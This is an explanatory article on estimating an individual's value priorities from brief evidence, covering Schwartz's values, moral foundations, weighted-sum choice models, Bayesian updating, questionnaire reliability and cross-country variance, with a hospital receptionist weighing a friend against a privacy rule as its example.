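# Inferring one person's value weights from a short conversation, with surveys as the starting point

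## What is a value weight, and what does inferring one involve?

Value inference means using what a person says or does to estimate how much different goals matter to them. Psychologists have long done this with questionnaires, and economists do something similar when they infer what people care about from their purchases. AI systems now have to do it with less evidence. An assistant that advises or acts for someone often has to guess how that person would resolve a conflict between two things they care about, and it may have only a few exchanges to base the guess on.

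Suppose a hospital receptionist's friend is waiting for a test result and asks her to look it up tonight. The hospital forbids staff to open a record unless their work requires it. The receptionist describes the situation to an AI assistant and asks what to do. The assistant may have information about the rule, the likely penalty and the usual advice, but not about how she ranks helping a friend against following the rules.

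Moore et al. (2019), in *Everyday Dilemmas*, call this kind of conflict a benevolence–integrity dilemma. In their example, a drenched man without his fare asks a bus driver to let him ride just this once. Letting him on would be kind, and she would not get caught, but the other passengers paid, and she would have to decide what to do about the next person who forgets his wallet. Many people don't see the rule as the moral side of such a case and the friend or stranger as the temptation. Participants in three of the studies in *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) rated someone who acted impartially as less morally good than someone who favoured a person close to them.

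### Values, preferences and beliefs

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. They are more abstract than attitudes and norms, which concern particular actions, objects or situations. For example, helping the people close to you is a value, while thinking that a particular hospital's privacy rule is too strict is an attitude.

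A preference is narrower still, because it ranks the options in one choice, such as opening the record tonight or refusing. A belief is what a person takes to be true. (Schwartz also describes values as beliefs tied to emotion, so the terms vary across the literature.) Preferences depend on both values and beliefs, so they are unreliable evidence of either. Suppose the receptionist refuses. She may care a great deal about rules, but she may also believe that the hospital checks every access log, or that her friend will get the result by breakfast anyway. If an assistant attributes a refusal based on these beliefs to how much she values rules, it will give her bad advice when the beliefs no longer apply, for example when access isn't logged.

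A value weight is how much one value counts for a person relative to their other values when the two conflict. The full set of one person's weights is their value profile. According to Schwartz (2022), the trade-off among competing values is what guides action, and people seldom notice their values' influence until two of them conflict. Most people agree that kindness and rules both matter, so asking about each separately gives an assistant little help with the receptionist.

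### Adding up the weights

The simplest formal account of such a trade-off is a sum. Each option gets a score for how far it serves each value, the person's weight multiplies each score, and the option's worth is the total:

worth of an option = (weight of value 1 × how far the option serves value 1) + (weight of value 2 × how far the option serves value 2) + …

The person chooses the option with the larger total. Suppose opening the record scores 9 out of 10 for helping the friend and 2 for following the rules, while refusing scores 3 and 6. Let *b* be the receptionist's weight on helping friends and *r* her weight on rules. Opening the record is then worth 9*b* + 2*r* and refusing is worth 3*b* + 6*r*, a difference of 6*b* − 4*r*. She opens it if *b* is more than two thirds of *r*. So someone who gives rules somewhat more weight than friends could still open the record, because opening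 it gains 6 points for helping the friend and loses only 4 for following the rules.

Now suppose the friend is merely impatient, and opening the record scores 5 instead of 9 on serving her. The difference becomes 2*b* − 4*r*, so only someone whose *b* is more than twice their *r* would open it. A person who says yes in the serious case and no in the trivial one has a ratio of *b* to *r* between two thirds and two. More cases with different stakes would narrow the range.

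Choices of this kind can reveal only relative weights. If *b* and *r* both double, every total doubles and the person still chooses the same option. A value that both options serve equally adds the same amount to each total, so it cancels in the comparison and the choice carries no information about its weight. The receptionist's decision, for example, reveals nothing about how much she cares for adventure or for nature.

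SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for software that fits models of choice, calls these two problems scale shift and location shift. Stata's manual likewise says that in the economist Daniel McFadden's choice model, only relative differences among the options' utilities (the economists' word for worth) matter.

People also waver, so statisticians usually add a random term to each option's total. The model then gives a probability for each option instead of picking one. Choices are steady when the weights are large relative to the random term and nearly random when they are small, so a person who cares strongly but answers carelessly can look exactly like a person who hardly cares.

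The sum also takes for granted that a person has fairly steady weights to find, which some psychologists doubt.

### Which values belong on the list

The model needs a list of values, and the most widely used one is Schwartz's. He derived ten basic values from three things every human group has to do: meet its members' biological needs, coordinate their actions, and survive as a group. In 2012, *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues) divided the same range into nineteen narrower values.

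| Basic value | What the person is after | Values in the 2012 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
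| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social expectations | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The other two of the nineteen values are face and humility. Face means protecting one's public image, and it sits between power and security. Humility sits between the conservative values and those concerned with others.

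The finer list can change a prediction by separating values that a single security score would combine. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, concern for the security of society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own security did not predict it.

Similarly, on the list of ten, conformity gives the receptionist a reason for each choice, since it covers both obeying the hospital and not upsetting her friend. The list of nineteen splits these into conformity–rules and conformity–interpersonal. Benevolence–dependability, which means being someone the group can rely on, seems to favour the friend, although it could favour her colleagues if they are the group she has in mind.

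The evidence for the nineteen values is good but uneven. Schwartz and colleagues tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries, with three questionnaire items for each value, and their analyses supported treating all nineteen as distinct. However, nearly two thirds of the participants were university students. The researchers also called dependability a tentative addition because earlier data gave it little support.

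Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement or tradition and conformity, share a motivation, so one act can often serve both. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The two main contrasts set self-direction and stimulation against security, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement against universalism and benevolence. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations, and notes that people can share the same pattern of conflicts and still differ greatly in which values they put first.

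The circle helps in estimating a profile from very little evidence, because evidence about one value is also weaker evidence about its neighbours and its opposites. If an opinion is linked most strongly to one value, its links to the others should decline in order around the circle. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people filled in a values scale and said whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who agreed tended to score higher on hedonism and universalism, while those who disagreed tended to score higher on conformity and tradition.

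The circle helps less when the choice is between a friend and a rule, because conformity–rules and benevolence–dependability are neither neighbours nor opposites on it. The value most at odds with keeping rules is self-direction in action, the wish to decide for oneself what to do. Benevolence and conformity in general both support cooperation, benevolence out of inner conviction and conformity to avoid trouble. So if the receptionist mentions how much she does for her friends, the assistant has probably learned little about her respect for rules. To learn how she weighs the two, it needs to hear about a case where they conflict.

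The main alternative list comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. Its best-known form has five entries: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). It is narrower than Schwartz's list because it covers only what people count as right and wrong, not goals such as pleasure or success. In the receptionist's case, care and loyalty would favour the friend, and authority would favour the hospital.

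Research on whistleblowing roughly tests whether relative weights on such a list predict anything. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked 83 people how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a family member for seven offences, ranging from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. They also scored each person on fairness relative to loyalty, using items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two forced-choice questions, one of which was whether a fair person or a loyal person is morally better.

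The relative score correlated with willingness to report at .28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness between people. Neither the fairness score nor the loyalty score alone reliably predicted willingness. This is consistent with the trade-off mattering more than either value by itself, but the comparison is imperfect because the separate scores left out the forced choices. Willingness also varied with the situation, averaging 5.32 on a seven-point scale for a stranger and 4.27 for a family member.

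Even with a good list of values, somebody has to decide which ones an option serves, and the person may see this differently from the modeller. Whistleblowing is usually described as a conflict between fairness and loyalty, but van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that it can also be a conflict between two loyalties, and that the decision depends on how abstractly the person thinks about the situation. For example, a receptionist who thinks of "the patients who trust us" faces a different choice from one who thinks of the software's access policy.

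### What people say and what they choose

Stated values are what a person says matters to them, in a questionnaire or in conversation. Revealed values are the weights that best explain the person's choices. In a short conversation, an assistant mostly gets evidence of stated values, though knowing the revealed values would often be useful.

People overstate how readily they would report wrongdoing, according to *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019). The paper cites an experiment in which only 9.4% of people reported wrongdoing when they had the chance. Its own data come from a 2010 survey that 42,020 US federal employees answered. Of the 3,770 who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, 1,764 said they had reported it to someone who could act, and 1,312 said they had not. Another 601 had told only friends, family,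 co-workers or someone the survey did not identify.

That is a reporting rate of about 47%, far above 9.4%. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, and the higher figure still relies on people's accounts of their own past conduct, which fall somewhere between stated values and observed choices.

Choices are not necessarily better evidence of a person's values than what the person says, because the values inferred from choices depend on which considerations the modeller includes. An employee who stays silent about wrongdoing may be loyal or may be afraid. Dungan and colleagues describe whistleblowers who suffered harassment, resigned under pressure or lost their jobs. If the modeller's list contains fairness and loyalty but not personal security, an employee who stays silent out of fear will appear to value loyalty.

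### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Inference about one person starts before that person has said anything. The prior is the set of probabilities that the assistant gives to the possible value profiles at that point. It might hold, from surveys, that most people give friends and rules fairly similar weights and that a few lean heavily one way. The likelihood is the probability that a person with a given profile would give the answer that the assistant then hears. The posterior is the set of probabilities for the profiles once the answer is in. Bayes' rule connects the three:

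probability of a profile after the answer ∝ probability of that answer given the profile × probability of the profile before the answer

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to," so the assistant does the multiplication for every profile and then rescales the results to sum to one. The posterior after one answer becomes the prior for the next.

An answer changes the estimate only to the extent that people with different value profiles would answer differently. If the receptionist says she would hate to let her friend down, the estimate should hardly change, because nearly anyone would say the same. Far fewer people could say they once reported a friend for opening a record, so the estimate should change a lot if she says that.

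The likelihood is also the hard part in practice. The additive model, with its random term, is one version, but a realistic version has to allow for politeness, misunderstanding, and what the person believes about the situation.

### The group average and the single remark

An assistant can go wrong by treating a person as their group's average. Suppose a survey found that hospital staff, on average, put rules above friends. An assistant that advised the receptionist on that basis alone would be using a prior with no spread, so nothing she said could change it. The average is a reasonable starting point if the assistant also takes from the survey how much hospital staff differ from one another.

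The inference can also go wrong by treating one remark as the person's whole character. Suppose the receptionist says early on that rules are there for a reason. Schwartz points out that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, so she could be strict about one matter and quite lenient about others. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* gives the example of someone who takes office equipment home and inflates expense claims, and predicts that people will judge a close friend who does this more leniently than a colleague. If the receptionist had a colleague in mind, her remark may not apply well to the friend who is waiting for a test result.

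In *Role Conflict and Personality*, the sociologists Stouffer and Toby (1951) looked for ways to connect people's answers about their obligations in specific situations with the study of personality. They were interested in how consistent a person is across different types of situation. One remark about rules cannot show that consistency, so the assistant would need to hear how she handles several conflicts, preferably ones in which the friend, the rule and the stakes all vary.

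## How precisely do questionnaires measure one person's values?

An assistant can't learn much about the receptionist from one remark about rules. A questionnaire is the obvious improvement, because everyone answers the same questions and there are usually several for each value. Most of the survey data an assistant could use to build its prior also comes from questionnaires. But their designers mostly wanted to compare groups or find out which opinions go with which values, and a questionnaire can work well for those purposes and still be quite bad at measuring one person's values.

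### The main instruments

Milton Rokeach's 1960s survey asks people to rank the values in each of two lists of 18. They have to decide, for example, whether equality matters more to them than an exciting life, so their answers are direct evidence of priorities. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, nevertheless argued against using it in the European Social Survey (ESS), because it left out tradition and power, was too long for a general survey, and was too abstract for people with little schooling.

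Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), relies mainly on ratings. It lists 57 abstract values, and people rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). One item is social justice, which a note defines as righting injustices and looking after the weak. People first choose their most and least important values from the list, then rate the others against those two. Schwartz (2021) points out in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that this method assumes people have worked-out abstract values and can report them accurately.

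The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) doesn't need that assumption. Respondents read a description of someone in a sentence or two, such as a woman who thinks it important to enjoy herself, and rate how much she is like them, choosing one of six answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The word "values" never appears. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), the direction of the comparison matters because people who compare the described person with themselves have only that person's goal to consider, whereas people who start from their own self-image may consider things unrelated to values.

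The PVQ comes in several lengths. The ESS used a 21-item form for its first eleven rounds, with two items for each of the ten values except universalism, which had three. The PVQ-RR, the latest full version, has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen narrower values.

For its 2025–26 round, the ESS switched to a new 20-item scale, which Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. The old item on rules combined two ideas, that people should do as they're told and that they should follow rules even when nobody is watching. The new item is only about never breaking rules, which makes it clearer, but scores from the old and new scales are not directly comparable. The new scale has only one item for each of the nineteen values, except achievement, which has two.

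The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has two parts. In one, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they judge right and wrong, for example whether somebody suffered emotionally. In the other, they agree or disagree with moral statements. The 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, uses only statements and asks how well each describes the person. It also splits fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they have earned). One of its equality statements is that the world would be better if everyone had the same income.

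The World Values Survey covers religion, politics, work and family, and researchers often infer values from the answers. Its best-known questions come from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who had people choose among goals for their country. Researchers classify people who put fighting rising prices and keeping order first as materialists, and those who put free speech and political participation first as postmaterialists.

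Schwartz objects that the goals people choose for their country are only indirect evidence of their personal goals. Someone might choose free speech out of tolerance, or because they belong to an intolerant fringe group and fear the government. He also cites research in which replacing "rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed the number of people who counted as materialists. An assistant that estimated one person's values from such an answer would partly measure the state of the economy.

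### From ratings to a profile

On the 21-item ESS scale, a person's score for a value is the mean of their ratings on the items that measure it, according to GESIS, a German social science institute. But some people rate only a few values highly and others rate nearly everything highly, so *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, the scoring guide for two short questionnaires, recommends correcting for each person's mean rating.

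The usual correction, centring, subtracts the person's mean rating across all items from each of their value scores. Suppose the receptionist scores 6 ("very much like me") for benevolence and 5 for conformity, and her mean rating over the whole questionnaire is 5. Her centred scores are +1 and 0. A colleague who scores 4 and 3, with a mean of 3, gets the same centred scores. If the receptionist just tends to give higher ratings, this is the right result, because the two women have the same priorities.

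The receptionist may really care more about everything, though. Centring removes that difference along with the rating habit, because the two look identical in the data. It also makes each person's scores add up to zero, so if the receptionist rates pleasure higher, her centred conformity score falls even though she hasn't changed her mind about conformity.

Centring doesn't correct for a tendency to give extreme ratings either. Someone who answers in 1s and 6s will seem to have much sharper priorities than someone who answers in 3s and 4s, even if both would make the same choices. Dividing by the spread of each person's ratings would remove this effect, but also any real difference between people in how strongly they prefer one value to another.

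Centred scores are also hard to use as value weights because many of them are negative. In a weighted sum, a negative score for conformity would count rule-following against an option. But a score of −0.3 means only that the person rated conformity items a little below her own average, not that she likes breaking rules. The ratings alone don't determine where zero lies or how many scale points make one value count twice as much as another, so a modeller has to decide both.

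Not all researchers accept centring. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* treats it as conventional but cites recent criticism of it and repeats its tests with uncentred scores. The short questionnaires' guide offers the alternative of leaving the ratings uncentred and entering each person's mean as a separate variable in the analysis. That works for a study of many people, but it doesn't produce a corrected profile for any one of them.

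### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not measurement error. Researchers most often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how many items there are for a value and how strongly the answers correlate. For *k* items with similar spreads and an average correlation of *r*:

alpha = (*k* × *r*) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

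If items correlate at .4, two of them give an alpha of .57, three give .67 and six give .80. The MFQ has six items for each foundation and would reach .80 if they correlated that strongly. But the original version mixes two kinds of question, so its correlations could well be lower.

The reliability then gives the standard error, the typical distance between a person's score and the score they would get without measurement error:

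standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of .6, the error in one person's score is 0.63 of the standard deviation between people, or well over half the typical difference between a person and the average. The table uses figures from Schwartz's comparison of his own instruments, and the error is calculated from the average reliability.

| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes | Average reliability (range across values) | Error in standard deviations |
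| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVS, ten values | 57 | 10–20 | .61 (.54–.71) | 0.62 |
| 21-item PVQ (ESS), ten values | 21 | 2–5 | .57 (.41–.70) | 0.66 |
| 40-item PVQ, ten values | 40 | 4–8 | .64 (.47–.75) | 0.60 |
| PVQ-RR, ten values | 57 | 4–8 | .77 (.62–.84) | 0.48 |
| PVQ-RR, nineteen values | 57 | 4–8 | .72 (.48–.84) | 0.53 |

The PVQ-RR is clearly the most reliable, and its single-sentence items let people finish it about as fast as the 40-item form. Schwartz and Cieciuch found slightly lower average reliabilities among 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, .76 for the ten values and .70 for the nineteen. The average was .84 for the four broad "higher-order" values, which include self-transcendence (mainly benevolence and universalism) and conservation (mainly security, conformity and tradition). Humility was the least reliable, at .47, and they suggest that there may be no short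 set of items that measures it reliably.

The averages hide differences in reliability that matter for the receptionist. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people in China, whose average age was about 21. Reliability was .73 for conformity–rules and .74 for benevolence–caring, but only .55 for benevolence–dependability. If those figures held for her, the questionnaire would measure her respect for rules better than her wish to be someone her friends can rely on.

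People can answer carefully and still produce a low alpha if the items measure different things. In *From Human Needs to Value-Driven Preferences*, a study of food consumers, the two hedonism items had an alpha of .78, while the pairs for conformity and tradition had alphas of .07 and .01. Taken literally, the last two alphas mean that those scores are almost all error. But on the 21-item ESS scale, one tradition item is about modesty and the other is about customs, and plenty of people keep up their customs without being modest. Both answers may be accurate but not belong in one score.

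Conversely, three near-identical questions will produce a high alpha while covering very little of a value. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* that measures such as alpha may not assess reliability accurately. They gave people the same personality questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, and correlated the two sets of scores.

A retest can also mislead, because a person's values may really have changed between the two tests, especially if the tests are far apart. When Sommer and colleagues tested the new ESS scale in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were now. The revised introduction to the scale includes the word "now".

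### Short forms

Fifty-seven questions are too many for a short conversation, so shorter questionnaires are appealing. In *The Development and Validation of Brief and Ultrabrief Measures of Values* (2017), Sandy, Gosling and colleagues cut the 40-item PVQ to twenty items and then to ten. They developed the two forms on 38,049 people and checked them on another 29,143. Both forms reproduced the pattern and size of the full questionnaire's correlations with other measures.

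This is good evidence that the short forms work for research on groups, where errors in individual scores largely average out. Scores for one person are much less precise. The ten-item form has a single question for each value, so the reliability of each score is *r* in the formula above. If *r* is .4, the error is 0.77 standard deviations. In the Short Schwartz Value Survey, respondents also give one rating per value, after reading its name and examples of what it covers. The survey comes with equations that combine the ten ratings into scores on two broad dimensions, which is a more realistic aim for so few answers.

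By the same formula, a questionnaire would need roughly 140 questions to measure all ten values precisely. Reducing the error to about a third of a standard deviation requires a reliability of .90, which takes 14 questions per value if the questions for each value correlate at .4.

### What the error does to one profile

These errors are easier to judge in points on the rating scale. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* (Oeschger, Makarova and colleagues, 2024) reports centred ESS scores for 1,149 people in the United Kingdom. The mean was 0.98 for benevolence (SD 0.64) and −0.30 for conformity (SD 1.05), so on average respondents rated benevolence 1.28 points above conformity.

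Suppose the receptionist is British and her answers match those averages exactly. If both scores have the ESS form's average reliability of .57, the standard error is 0.42 points for benevolence and 0.69 for conformity. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the scores is √(0.42² + 0.69²), or about 0.81 points. The 95% range for her gap runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, so she might care far more about the people close to her than about conforming, or slightly less. This calculation uses only her own answers, and shrinking her scores towards the average would narrow the range.

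A gap between two scores is often less reliable than either score, because it includes the errors of both. When two scores have equal spreads, the reliability of the difference between them is:

(average reliability − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores)

If two scores each have a reliability of .6 and don't correlate, the difference between them also has a reliability of .6. If they correlate at .3, as neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle might, the reliability of the difference falls to .43. If they correlate at −.3, as opposing values might, it rises to .69. A questionnaire therefore measures a preference for novelty over security more reliably than a preference for tradition over conformity.

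### Flattering answers and forced choices

The standard error covers only random error. It does not include any tendency to give answers that look good, because someone who flatters themselves the same way every time can still get consistent scores.

Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that four of the PVQ's six answer options express some degree of similarity and only two express dissimilarity because people tend to think it socially desirable to call a value important. The additional similarity options spread the answers out by allowing finer distinctions at the end of the scale that people use most, but they don't make the answers more honest.

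Centring would solve the problem only if people exaggerated the importance of every value equally, and they probably don't. Across the 49 groups, the median centred average was 0.79 for benevolence–caring and −1.40 for power–dominance (control over other people). Most people may really have those priorities, but someone who enjoys giving orders also has a reason not to admit it. Nobody can separate the two explanations using the ratings alone.

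When people agree about what is admirable, there are also smaller differences between them to measure. Of the ten values, benevolence had the smallest spread of scores in both the British and the Swiss samples that Oeschger and colleagues analysed.

Ranking solves part of this problem, since people can't put every admirable value at the top. But ranking 18 values at once is hard. *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, by Lee, Soutar and Louviere, proposes replacing the SVS's ratings with best–worst scaling, in which people see a few values at a time and pick the most and least important. With four values, those two picks settle five of the six pairwise comparisons. Because people no longer rate the values, a tendency to give high ratings or to use the ends of the scale no longer affects the results.

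Like centring, this method gives only relative importance, and a researcher can't tell from one set of four whether a preference is narrow or overwhelming. People can still pick whichever value sounds best. Asking the receptionist to choose between "loyalty to friends" and "respect for patients' privacy" would make her rank one above the other, but she would be choosing between phrases, without a real friend waiting for a result.

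A few measures come closer to measuring an actual trade-off. Participants in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* completed the PVQ-RR and also made nine choices about how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. Those choices cover only the conflict between self-interest and generosity, so an assistant would need a different set to learn how someone weighs friends against rules.

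### Comparing groups and placing individuals

The averages for conformity in the British and Swiss samples differ by only 0.16 points, less than a quarter of the error in one person's score. Oeschger and colleagues could still detect the difference easily, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. For the 1,149 British respondents it is 1.05 divided by √1,149, or about 0.03 points. (Whether people in the two countries understood the questions in the same way is a separate problem, and larger samples don't fix it.)

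Large samples also help explain why the ESS form looks better in some comparisons than its reliability would suggest. In Schwartz's comparison, all ten values were distinct in 79% of the ESS samples, against 30% for the SVS and 44% for the 40-item PVQ. But every ESS sample had more than 1,000 people, while most of the others had 150 to 300. Schwartz and Cieciuch also cite a stricter statistical test that could separate only seven of the ten values using the ESS form.

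The 21-item ESS scale and the 20-item form are therefore good choices for comparing large groups, and the 10-item form will do when space is very short. The World Values Survey is suited to studying broad change in whole societies. None of them can place an individual with much confidence. On the ESS scale, someone who scores exactly average on a value could really be anywhere from about the 10th to the 90th percentile.

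The PVQ-RR is the best of these questionnaires for measuring one person, especially when it is scored on the four higher-order values. With a reliability of .84, the same range runs from about the 22nd to the 78th percentile. That is precise enough to identify people with strong leanings, but not to rank those near the middle. Each higher-order score also combines several narrower values. Self-transcendence covers concern for friends, strangers and nature, so the receptionist could score highly on it because she cares about pollution.

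An assistant advising her doesn't need all ten values, though. If only her friend and the rules are at stake, 14 questions about each would come to 28, fewer than the 40 in the PVQ.

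## How much does a person's country or group reveal about their values?

Even 28 questions are too many for a short conversation. But the assistant may already know the receptionist's country, age and job, and it could look up how people like her answered a survey. How much that helps depends on how closely people in the same group agree.

### Differences between and within countries

To measure this, researchers divide the variation in scores into the differences between countries' averages and the differences between people and their own country's average. The country's share of the total is:

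country's share = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The share would be 1 if everyone in a country had the same score, and 0 if every country had the same average.

Country explains on average only 2–12% of the variance in values between individuals, according to the summary of Fischer and Schwartz's work by Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed Schwartz Value Survey ratings from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, Portrait Values Questionnaire answers from 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most.

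Fischer and Schwartz concluded that only conformity values seemed to be good candidates for measuring a culture's shared outlook. The receptionist's country may therefore be a better clue to her respect for rules than to her concern for her friend.

Fischer and Schwartz ruled out the objection that people rate themselves against those around them, which would hide real differences between countries. For example, a strict person in a strict country might call herself only moderately strict. They also ruled out differences in how people use rating scales as an explanation.

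A share of variance sounds more useful than it is. Knowing someone's country reduces the typical error of a guess as follows:

error knowing the country = error without knowing it × √(1 − country's share)

If country explains 10% of the variance, knowing a person's country cuts the prediction error by only about 5%, because the square root of .90 is about .95.

Countries differ much more on some other subjects. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated the country's share for 243 World Values Survey variables, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. The share averaged 31% for questions about sexuality and 26% for religion. Countries differed a great deal in how important people considered religion, but hardly at all in how important they considered family.

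The last column of the table shows what these shares mean for a guess about one person. For a country whose average is one standard deviation above the mean of all the country averages, it gives the percentage of people who score above the overall average. This assumes that scores are bell-shaped with the same spread in every country. A guess without any information would be right 50% of the time.

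| Subject | Country's share | Cut in typical error | People above the overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values, low end of the range | 2% | 1% | 56% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 5% | 62% |
| Values, high end of the range | 12% | 6% | 64% |
| Migration; corruption | 17% | 9% | 67% |
| Religion | 26% | 14% | 72% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 17% | 75% |

If the receptionist were asking about sex before marriage, her country would be a fairly good clue to her opinion. But an assistant that assumed everyone in such a country was above average would be wrong about one person in four. In Palikot and colleagues' analysis, country accounted for no more than half of the variation in any variable, so people differed at least as much within countries as between them.

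The figures for values probably understate the country's importance a little, because random error in people's answers adds to the variation within countries but hardly affects the average of a large sample. Suppose country explains 10% of the variance in scores with a reliability of .57, the average for the 21-item ESS form. Country would then explain about 17.5% of the variance in people's actual values (.10 divided by .57), and knowing it would cut the error in guessing those values by 9% instead of 5%.

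Age and occupation also help predict a person's values. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared teachers with college students in more than 50 countries. The two groups' average profiles correlated at .93, but the groups differed reliably on eight of the ten values. For example, teachers gave more weight to security, tradition and conformity, and students gave more to hedonism and stimulation. If country explained 10% of the variance and age and occupation together explained another 10%, knowing all three would cut the prediction error by about 11%.

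### The same value, different acts

These results are hard to reconcile with how different foreigners' values can seem. Hanel and colleagues cite a survey in which three quarters of Ontarians felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own. The researchers suggest that people in different countries may share a value but associate different acts with it. For example, Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do, but support gender equality less.

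Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales, most of them students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. Some typical examples differed between the countries, although people within each country also varied a lot. In a second study with 677 people, participants could match examples to the right values even when only people from another country had given those examples.

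Some of the differences may come from the method. The study covered 23 values but each participant described only four, so most values had 25 to 40 descriptions per country. The Brazilian answers were on average more than twice as long as the Indian ones, some of which the researchers struggled to interpret.

Differences of this kind change how far an option serves a value in the weighted sum, but not the value's weight. Two receptionists could give loyalty the same weight and still decide differently, because one takes it to mean doing favours and the other staying out of a friend's private business. An assistant that mistook this for a difference in weights would misjudge both receptionists in other situations.

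### The ecological fallacy

Many well-known findings about culture describe how country averages relate to each other. Assuming that the same relations hold among individuals is the ecological fallacy.

Suppose three countries have average conformity scores of 3, 4 and 5, and their average benevolence scores are also 3, 4 and 5, so countries with more conformity have more benevolence. Suppose also that, within each country, people who score a point above average on conformity score a point below average on benevolence. If the receptionist turns out to be unusually strict about rules for her country, the assistant should lower its estimate of her benevolence, whereas an assistant that relied on the country averages would raise it.

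Two values can be related differently across countries than across individuals because differences between countries and differences between individuals have different causes. A country's laws and history may affect everyone who lives there, so they can't easily explain why two neighbours disagree. Differences in temperament can explain that, but they largely cancel out in a national average. Schwartz uses a separate list of seven cultural values, including hierarchy and harmony, to compare societies. Those values are not suitable for a model of one person without evidence that they also describe differences between people.

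Van Hoy, Rzeszutek and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,915 psychotherapists in 12 European countries for *Burnout among psychotherapists*. Individual therapists who cared more about self-transcendence and openness to change had less burnout, while those who cared more about conservation and self-enhancement had more. Countries' average values had no significant relation to burnout, but with only 12 countries, the study could easily have missed one.

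How a person's values relate to each other can also vary by country. Schwartz's circle contrasts growth values (self-transcendence and openness) with self-protection values (conservation and self-enhancement). *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* reports that this contrast is pronounced only in more economically developed countries. In most countries, the main contrast is between values that focus on other people and values that focus on oneself. An answer about security may therefore imply different things about someone's other values depending on where they live.

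### Whether the scores mean the same thing

Comparing countries' averages also assumes that a questionnaire works in the same way in each country, a property that statisticians call measurement invariance. They test it by treating each answer as a sum:

answer = starting level + (loading × strength of the person's value) + error

The loading is how much the answer rises as the value gets stronger. The starting level is how high people tend to answer regardless of how strongly they hold the value.

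The weakest form of measurement invariance, configural invariance, requires only that the same questions measure the same values in each country. To compare how values relate to other variables across countries, researchers also need equal loadings (metric invariance). To compare averages, they need equal intercepts as well (scalar invariance).

Suppose a translation makes a question about obeying rules sound milder, so that everyone in one country answers half a point higher. If the other conformity questions had the same problem, the country would look half a point more conforming than it is, and the assistant would start with too high an estimate for everyone who lived there. Half a point is nearly half the standard deviation between individuals in the British data. Comparisons between two people who had answered the same translation would still be valid.

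Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR for invariance across their 49 groups, which used 32 language versions. Earlier, Schwartz and Bardi used the Schwartz Value Survey to check whether the values formed the expected structure in each sample. The values did so in all 13 national or near-representative samples and in all but six of the other 110. In those six, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, people's answers did not separate several of the values. This check is closer to configural than to scalar invariance, so passing it doesn't guarantee that national averages are comparable.

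### Averages that describe nobody

A national average can also mislead even when the questionnaire works perfectly. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) object in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* that averaging treats people as if they were similar questions on one scale. People in the same country can have almost opposite value profiles, and the average hides that disagreement.

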